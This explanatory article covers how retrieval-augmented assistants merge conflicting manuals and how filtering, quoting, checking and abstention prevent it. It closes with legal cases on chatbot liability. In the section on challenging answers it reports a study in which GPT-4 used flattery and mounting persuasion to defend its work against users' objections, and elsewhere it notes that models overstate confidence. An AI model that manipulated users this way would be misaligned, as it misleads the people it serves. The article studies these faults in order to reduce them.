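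Loading is also a good time to look for contradictions. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a check that uses a language model to find conflicts between each new passage and similar ones already in the index. The user has to resolve any conflict before the new passage is added. On documents with contradictory revisions, this reduced the share of affected questions with contaminated prompts from 85% to 18%. The check requires extra model calls and some of the user's time. It would also flag Manuals A and B, although neither is wrong. The user should then label both, since deleting one would leave its pump without a procedure.

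### Asking for the missing detail

A technician who asks how to clear "the low-pressure alarm" has left out the detail that determines which manual applies. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why this is hard to detect. The competing meanings of an ambiguous question are present in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing, and a model can silently assume a value for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents mostly answered incomplete requests without noting that anything was missing. When they did note it, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

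*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes a model of 3 billion parameters trained to decide whether a question needs clarifying and to write the clarifying question. The paper compares it with larger models that were given only instructions. The test included clear questions that look ambiguous, such as one about "this division" from a user who had already named the division.

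| Model | Ambiguous questions it flagged | Clear questions it let through | Clear but ambiguous-looking questions it let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| Trained 3B model | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o missed half of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol needlessly asked for clarification on half of those that only looked ambiguous. The trained model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. But a similar small trained model also beat the untrained ones on banking and telecommunications, which its training didn't cover.

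He and colleagues check for ambiguity twice, once in the conversation and once in the retrieved passages. The conversation may not show that the pump comes in two models, so the ambiguity appears only when the search returns both manuals. If it returns only Manual A, the check misses the ambiguity. When a few known details determine which procedure applies, a fixed rule is more dependable. The software can require the pump model before it shows any procedure, or read it from the work order.

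The wording of the question matters because users may not know what their product is called. For two or three options, He et al. list each with a short answer. For four to eight, they list only the names, and for more than that they ask an open question. For a hazardous procedure, listing only the names seems safer even with two options, since a technician might act on the short answer. It would be enough to ask, "Is it a model 200 or a model 300? The number is on the nameplate."

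### Filtering before ranking

Once the assistant knows the case, the search can discard every passage that does not cover it and rank only the rest:

results(x) = the k passages d with the highest cos(q, d), among those whose scope covers the case x

With a filter on the model number, Manual A never enters the ranking, so its slightly higher similarity score no longer matters.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) shows why ranking alone works poorly in a large collection. Its index held 508,714 passages from the filings of 5,210 companies. When a question named Moderna, topic similarity outweighed the company name, and the search missed answers contained entirely in one document. The paper concludes that filtering by company registration number would very likely fix this, but it did not test such a filter. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested filtering by software version, which more than doubled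 one model's accuracy.

A filter adds almost no computation to a search, but somebody has to label the passages. A filter can also be too broad. The industrial system in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) restricts each search to a product category. A category such as "pumps" would keep both manuals, and even a filter on the model number keeps Document C, which covers all models.

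A wrong label does more damage than a low similarity score. If someone labels Manual B "model 200", the filter hides it from every question about the model 300. Some systems drop the filter when it fails. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes one that then relies on similarity alone. For procedures, this brings back the risk of merging manuals without warning the user, so the assistant should report the failure instead.

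Labels can't easily express a condition such as "Gold members who spent over $500". A language model can instead judge whether the case meets each rule's condition, as in Sun and colleagues' system. That system fixed 68.2% of the Wikipedia sentences when the model judged whether the sentence met the rule's condition, compared with 63.6% when it judged whether the rule was relevant. The method needs a separate judgment for every rule, or 119 for each Wikipedia sentence, so it makes sense to apply simple filters first.

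### Flagging conflicts between sources

Several systems measure disagreement among the retrieved passages before the model writes. In the system that Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe, a small language model reads each passage and gives every possible answer an evidence score. With M possible answers, a passage whose scores add up to E yields:

belief in an answer = its score / (E + M)

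ignorance = M / (E + M)

Suppose that Manual A gets a score of 8 for "close the valve" and 0 for "leave it open", and Manual B gets the reverse. Each manual then has a belief of 0.8 in its own instruction and an ignorance of 0.2. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their shared ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system adds 60% of the conflict to the shared ignorance:

uncertainty = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

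It answers normally below 0.35, explains the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above. Here it would tell the technician that the sources disagree.

On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory sources, Hossain and colleagues compared this system with Corrective RAG, a method that checks the quality of retrieved passages. The system's hallucination rate was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, and it properly explained 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2%. It also abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions was nearly the same. *ConflictRAG* (2026) limits language model use by screening passages with a small classifier and sending only selected cases to the model. The paper reports an F1 score of 88.7% for detecting conflicts and improvements of 5.3% to 6.1% in correctness.

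A warning is better than a silent merge, but it leaves the technician to choose a manual. Each manual is right about its own pump, so the two don't really disagree. A warning also wouldn't catch the 15-minute wait or the log entry, because no other passage contradicts them. Conflict detection is more useful when it runs after the scope filter. If two current documents for the model 300 still disagree, the organisation has found an error in its own manuals.

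### Choosing one document and quoting it

Before writing any step, the assistant should select a governing document that covers the product and the task, is current, and has the necessary authority. If two documents qualify and disagree, a person has to decide between them. If none qualifies, the assistant should decline to give a procedure.

Fan and colleagues' two-call applicability check can select the passages that apply. It cut tempting wrong answers from 70.8% to 16.4%. Software should remove the rejected passages before the second call so that the model can't use them in the answer. Sun and colleagues also withhold the conditions of the accepted rules from the model that writes the answer, so that it can't reconsider whether those rules apply. The check requires an extra call, and an error in the first call may remove the right manual.

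Quoting the source prevents the model from adding steps or changing numbers. In VerbatimRAG, a system from Recski and colleagues, a model marks the useful parts of the retrieved passages, and the user sees only those words. They present this as question answering without hallucinations, which is true in the narrow sense that every word comes from a real document.

Quoting a document doesn't ensure that it applies to the question. One test question was about the conditions in a particular paper on parsing, the automatic analysis of grammar. All five retrieved passages came from other papers on parsing, and people had to read them closely to tell which were useful. The researchers examined 100 retrieved passages and found that 53 were irrelevant to the questions they were retrieved for.

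Choosing what to quote is also difficult. The best model reached an F1 score of only 53.6% for marking the same words as human annotators, and the best general language model reached 48.7%. The scores are low partly because it isn't always clear which words an answer needs. But leaving a sentence out of a procedure can remove a safety step. Software can avoid this by printing the whole procedure, from its title to its last step, once the model has identified it. The result may be longer than the technician wanted, and the assistant can't adapt it to an unusual situation.

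### Telling the model to use only the documents

An instruction to "use only the documents" takes almost no effort to add, and it changes what models do. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with no facts in the prompt. The F1 score was 29.9% with a permissive instruction and 3.5% with a strict one, which suppressed answers from memory. According to the paper, a working search would rarely leave the prompt empty, so this result does not measure how much the instruction lowers F1 in normal use. The same kind of instruction can do harm when a passage is wrong, as Zhou and colleagues found with their planted errors.

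The prompt should also tell the model what to do when the documents contain no answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an "I don't know" instruction in half of its prompts. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

For the pump, "use only the documents" might prevent the log entry in step 5, but not steps 1 and 3, which come from the documents. "Copy the steps of Manual B in order, and say so if it has no procedure for this alarm" is a better instruction, but the model can still fail to follow it. A stricter system withholds or revises any claim without adequate support. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls this hard grounding and notes that it makes answers easier to audit, but may lose some answers when the search fails or the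 automatic check misjudges support.

### Checking the finished answer

Chong compared one check on finished answers with three improvements to the search. The experiment tested every combination of these four features (a factorial design), which made 16 versions of the assistant. Each version answered 24 questions with each of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok 4.3, giving 759 usable answers in total. The documents covered data protection, staff rules, AI regulation, procurement and cybersecurity.

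The check identifies each piece of information the question asks for and looks for it in the answer. If any piece is missing, the assistant searches again and rewrites the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference answers.

| Feature | Mean score without it | Mean score with it | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for missing information | 3.85 | 4.24 | 0.48 |
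| Search by table of contents, then load full pages | 3.95 | 4.13 | 0.22 |
| Split the question into several searches | 3.98 | 4.10 | 0.14 |
| Add neighbouring passages under the same heading | 4.04 | 4.04 | −0.01 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so the check raised scores by about half a standard deviation. Scores averaged 4.31 with the check alone and 4.11 with all three search features together. Only the first two effects remained statistically significant after a correction for testing four features.

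Versions of the assistant with the check were also much slower, averaging 210 seconds per question compared with 92 seconds without it. The check helped most on questions that asked for a complete list, adding 0.65 points, compared with only 0.09 on simple questions.

Chong concludes that checking answers matters more than improving the search. The result supports this for the features tested, but the check includes a second search and a new answer, so the gain doesn't come from checking alone. The significance tests treat 759 answers to the same 24 questions as independent, which overstates the certainty. Two human raters scored a sample of answers lower than Claude did, but two other language models rescored the full set and also found that the check helped. All the documents were rules and policies, so results might differ for equipment manuals.

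More importantly for the pump, this check tests for missing information, not whether each step applies. The merged answer could pass because it contains a full set of instructions for the alarm. A check for merged procedures should instead apply the whole-procedure standard from testing and compare the answer with Manual B for added, missing and reordered steps. If the assistant quotes its steps, ordinary software can do most of this comparison.

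### Removing, replacing or rewriting a bad step

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to repair unsupported statements. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Their detector flagged 916 answers. Software split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated how likely it was that the source supported each one. Claims below 50% were sent for repair.

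The first method deleted the claim, the second replaced it with similar text from the source, and the third had a language model rewrite it. Replacements and rewrites had to pass another check, and the system deleted the claim if none did.

| Treatment | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content (Qwen) | The same (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
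| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. A third judge, Gemma, produced the same ranking but still marked about 95% of answers as faulty after deletion. The judges' ratings differed so much from one another and from the human labels that the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were useful, and a system can score well on this test by deleting most of what it wrote.

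The main weakness was the model that selected which claims to repair. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims that could be matched to the human labels, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Partly because of these false flags, the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean.

In one computer instruction from the study, the section to scroll to was "Web browser" in the source but "Default browser" in the answer. Deletion removed the step, while the other two methods corrected the name. In a procedure, removing a wrong step may be as dangerous as leaving it in. Replacing it with source text is also risky if the software searches all the retrieved passages, because the closest match for "close the inlet valve" is the sentence in Manual A that it came from. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested whether the sources supported the answers, so their results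 don't show how well any of the repairs would handle a supported step that doesn't apply.

When a procedure has a clear governing document, it's therefore safer to discard the whole draft and show that document's steps. Repairing individual claims works better for explanations and summaries, where the assistant can remove one sentence without making the next one dangerous.

The automatic checker needs testing as well. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) warns that if developers treat the checker's verdicts as the truth, its errors pass unnoticed into every later measurement. The software around the checker can also introduce errors. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two question-answering systems and first reported that the wiki's claims had much better support. However, the software had truncated the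 evidence for nearly all of the other system's claims. With the full passages, 57 of 132 verdicts changed and the result reversed.

### The pump question from start to finish

The technician has specified the model 300, so the assistant does not need to ask which model it is. The next table shows which measure would prevent each fault in the original answer and which would catch it if the first failed.

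| Fault | First measure to stop it | Second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, "Close the inlet valve", from Manual A | The filter on the model number removes Manual A | Comparison with Manual B, where the valve stays open |
| Step 3, "Wait 15 minutes", from Document C | A filter on the task removes filter service | Selection of Manual B as the governing document |
| Step 5, "Log the alarm", from no document | Quoting leaves no room for an added step | A check for support |
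| Missing instruction to leave the valve open | Printing Manual B's whole procedure | A check that every step in Manual B is in the answer |

Steps 2 and 4 pass every test. The assistant then prints three instructions: leave the inlet valve open, vent the casing to below 2 bar and hold Reset for 10 seconds.

One early mistake can make all the later safeguards fail. If someone swapped the labels on Manuals A and B, the filter would remove Manual B, the assistant would choose Manual A and quote it perfectly, and every step would pass the final check. Someone should therefore open the manuals to check that the labels are right, especially for hazardous procedures.

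### When to abstain

After these checks, the assistant still has to decide whether the answer is reliable enough to show. Let p be the chance that it is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of no answer, with a right answer costing nothing. Answering costs (1 − p)W on average, and abstaining costs A. Answering is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)W < A, which means p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as no answer, then W = 20, A = 1 and the bar is 1 − 1/20 = 95%. The bar is 99% if a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, and 50% if it is twice as bad. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces the idea of answering only above such a threshold to work by Chow in 1970.

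For a procedure, p is the chance that the whole procedure is right. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, p is about 95.1% for five steps, just above the 95% threshold, and about 90.4% for ten.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, which means that answers given a 95% chance of being right are right 95% of the time. If an assistant reports 95% for answers that are right only 80% of the time, each answer carries an average penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4, four times the penalty for abstaining. The assistant still answers because the probability it reports meets the threshold.

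Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve this. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, earlier studies found that models tend to overstate their confidence and that announcing a penalty for errors barely changed how often they abstained. One of these studies did find a benefit when software applied a cutoff to the model's stated confidence afterwards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule used in training can reward a model for answering only when its chance of being right is above the cutoff, but doesn't ensure that the model estimates that chance accurately.

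A confidence score can be useful without being calibrated. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the cutoff cannot increase the error rate among the remaining answers, provided that less confident answers are at least as likely to be wrong as more confident ones. A score that is always 15 points too high can meet this condition because it still ranks the answers correctly, but a cutoff of 95% then lets through answers with only an 80% chance of being right.

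In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.0% to 74.3%. The error rate among those answers fell from 27.1% to 21.0%. With a penalty of W = 20 for a wrong answer and A = 1 for a refusal, the total penalty per 100 questions falls from about 471 to 338. Refusing all 100 would bring a penalty of only 100, so with these values the model should not answer at either cutoff.

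An organisation can do the same calculation on its own graded test questions and choose the cutoff with the lowest total cost. This avoids relying on the model's percentages, but it requires a large test set. If an assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 89% to 98%. The test questions also need to resemble real ones. An assistant that is well calibrated on average may still be overconfident about the model 300 if most of the test questions are about the model 200.

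### Questions that need several documents

Many good answers combine sources, so a strict one-document rule would prevent them. An assistant that used only the general returns policy would wrongly refuse the return of the washing machine in Shanmugam and Deb's example, and one that used only Manual B would leave out a site rule on eye protection.

The research partly supports this objection. With one language model, Sun and colleagues' applicability method got 65.6% of single-transaction basketball problems right, compared with 55.7% for the best similarity search. When two transactions interacted, the same model got 36.2% right with applicability and up to 46.4% with similarity. The second language model they tested showed no such loss. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that splitting passages into single facts lowered scores on questions that required linking several facts, so a system built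 for exact rules can also make it harder to combine facts legitimately.

Combining more material can also produce more unsupported claims. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* compared answers from an ordinary search with answers from a wiki that a language model had compiled. The wiki answers were better at bringing ideas together, but over 13 questions they made 316 claims, compared with 150 for the ordinary search. If claims without a citation count as unsupported, about 100 of the wiki's claims had support and 92 did not, compared with 71 and 34 for the ordinary search. A researcher looking for ideas might prefer the wiki, but a technician using it would have far more unsupported claims to check.

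For procedures, a workable compromise is to take the sequence of steps from one governing document and use another document only if the governing one refers to it or if that document's own scope covers the case. The assistant prints each addition separately, with its source, so the eye-protection rule would appear above Manual B's steps as "Site rule for all pumps". The assistant would leave out Document C's 15-minute wait because it belongs to a different task.

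This arrangement doesn't suit the washing machine return, because no single document covers the whole decision. The assistant has to combine rules, and it should list each one with the fact that makes it apply: major appliance, Gold membership, price above $500. If the membership record is missing, the assistant should ask for it before deciding.

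## Acting on an answer, and who is responsible when it is wrong

A technician reading an answer beside a pump usually can't see which safeguards the assistant has, but can compare the answer with the manual. That comparison can reveal a merged procedure, whatever caused it.

### A check that takes a few minutes

1. Open the document that the assistant cites. If it cites none, find the manual for the equipment directly.
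2. Check that the document covers the case, including the model on the nameplate, the task, and the edition and its date.
3. Read the whole procedure there, from any warnings above the first step to the end, including a continuation on the next page.
4. Follow the document, not the answer. If the answer has a step that the document lacks, stop and ask somebody who knows the equipment before doing it.

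This is quicker than a full trace because it doesn't explain where each wrong step came from. If the assistant cites Manual A, the technician sees that it covers the model 200 and looks for the right manual. If it cites Manual B, the technician reads the procedure and sees that the valve stays open and there is no 15-minute wait. In the Cessna case, a technician who opened page 338 would have found a diagram and no procedure.

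The check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the answer contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the check takes 3 minutes, 5% of answers are harmful and the check catches 80% of those. The check is then worthwhile if an uncaught harmful error does more harm, on average, than losing 75 minutes of work. A wrong valve position could easily do more harm than that.

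People still skip such checks. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that checking can use up the time the tool saved. It also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A supervisor who regularly asks which page of the manual a technician used might therefore do more good than another on-screen warning.

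Some evidence suggests that warnings alone do little to stop people from accepting wrong answers. The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, describes an experiment in which people used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond its abilities. They performed 23% worse than people working without it, and even those who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output. They had no manual to check, though, so a technician who can easily open the right document may do better.

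### Why "are you sure?" is a weak check

Asking the assistant to confirm its answer is easier than opening a manual. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned its work. The paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, comes from researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

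When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. Further questions brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant still objected, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The two figures are consistent if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them tried to check the model's work, which would be fewer than a third.

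Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model tested, GPT-4, dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both points limit what the study can show about procedures. A valve position is either right or wrong, but a model can keep defending a reasonable investment without being mistaken. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 often argued further when challenged, but it doesn't measure how often a newer assistant would defend a wrong step.

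Some models do the opposite and give way. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot admits the mistake and then makes another. Neither a defence nor an apology helps much unless the assistant gives up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Suppose that 10% of its answers are wrong, and that when challenged it defends 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a defence, the chance that the answer is wrong is

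(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 9%

The challenge has reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%. If the assistant abandons its original answer, there is still an 82% chance that the answer was right.

A narrower question works better. The models that Fan and colleagues tested often recognised that a rule did not apply when asked about it directly. The technician could ask, "Which page of the model 300 manual has this step?" and then open the page. Walsh also recommends checking facts outside the chat. The article suggests that organisations use separate "judge agents", language models that criticise other models' answers, although these need testing too.

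### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline bore the loss from a wrong answer that nobody had caught.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, which ruled out claims after travel.

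Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

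The link did not help Air Canada either. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The fares and charges listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, because two of its sums are $10 out.)

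Opening the link would have shown Moffatt the contradiction before paying, and would probably have prevented 15 months of dispute. But Moffatt would still have had two conflicting statements from the same airline, and only the airline could have said which one it would honour.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot was built, so the reply could have come from a language model or from a script an employee wrote years earlier. The case is therefore about who is responsible for a wrong procedure, but it isn't evidence that a retrieval-based assistant merged sources or filled a gap.

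### Two German rulings

Two German courts ruled in May 2026 that AI-generated answers counted as the company's own conduct or statements. Both cases look more like merging sources than Moffatt's does.

#### The doctors' titles

Two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, although neither had completed any specialist training. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of 12 May 2026 on its website.

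Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on material in a vector database, such as the company's web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false statement about the two directors' qualifications. But the website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company as specialists in plastic, reconstructive and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot may have applied those doctors' title to the directors, but nobody established the cause.

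The court did not need to know what caused the false claims to reach its decision. Aesthetify argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. They noted that after the complaint, Aesthetify had the prompt changed so that the chatbot gave neutral answers to questions containing "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress the word. These changes stopped the false claims, but they probably also prevent the chatbot from correctly describing any real specialists on the staff.

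The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Moffatt decisions as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as ordinary web pages.

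#### The publishers and the scam warning

In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich regional court considered Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's online shop. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the shop to subscription traps, frequent changes of name and two other companies.

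The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary. None of the linked pages connected either one with the other companies. Anyone who opened the first link and checked which business it was about would have found the mistake.

Google argued that users could see from the links that the information came from other websites, and that users knew they had to check it. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not usually remove liability for making it. It added that the overview was complete in itself and gave users no reason to look further. This is the judges' view of how people read, and neither the judgment nor the consultant study measures how often users open citations. Axios also lists plausible citations among the reasons users miss wrong answers, but gives no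 figures.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because Google's AI had organised the material under its own headings, added advice and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the search results. The judges also reasoned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have nobody to sue over less obvious ones, since none of the linked websites had made the false claim. The same problem would arise with any merged statement whose sources are all correct.

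The publishers had complained on 2 February, and the court found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but had not. It granted an interim injunction against most of the disputed statements. Security Management reported that Google announced an appeal and stressed that the decision was "not yet final".

A Berlin court reached a different result four days later in a trademark case, which SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares with the Munich case. In the Berlin case, AI Overviews had named branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. The court found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, partly because the text reflected the search results and every statement linked to a matching result. Trademark law and the law on reputation involve different questions, so the two rulings do not establish a general rule. They are consistent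 with the idea that a provider faces more legal risk when an answer goes beyond its sources.

### Assistants used only by staff

Given these cases, organisations whose assistants serve the public have little reason to rely on the defence that the software acted by itself or that the correct text was one click away. This conclusion is provisional, because Moffatt's case binds no other court and appeals could change both German rulings.

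None of the cases concerned an employee who followed an internal assistant. Moffatt's claim rested on the airline's duty to a customer, the Hamm ruling concerned advertising to consumers, and the Munich ruling concerned the reputation of outside companies. A German dental magazine article, ZWP's *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026), also raises the question of responsibility for internal aids to diagnosis and treatment planning, but the Hamm court ruled only on a public chatbot.

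The situation closest to Moffatt's case is one where a support agent reads a customer a wrong refund procedure from an internal assistant. The reasoning in that case would probably apply, because the company has given the customer false information through an employee. The customer would be even less likely to notice the error, since only the agent could see the source.

If the technician closes the inlet valve and damages the employer's own pump, no customer has been misled. Employment law would govern whether the employer can discipline the technician, and the supply contract would govern whether it can recover the loss from the software supplier. An injury would raise questions of workplace safety law. The Canadian and German decisions do not resolve any of these questions.

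Part of the reasoning might work against staff. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. A trained technician whose employer has told them to open the manual first has a reason to check. But an employer that allows no time for checking, or provides an assistant that doesn't cite its sources, would have a weaker case for blaming the technician.

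Complaints matter too. The Munich court noted that Google had not checked its overview after the publishers complained, but Aesthetify quickly corrected its chatbot and still lost. A technician who reports a bad step puts the employer on notice, as the publishers did with Google. The employer should stop the assistant from giving that procedure until somebody has checked it. The employer should also keep the question, answer, retrieved passages and edition of each document. In a later dispute, those records will show what the assistant told the technician and whether the right manual was available.
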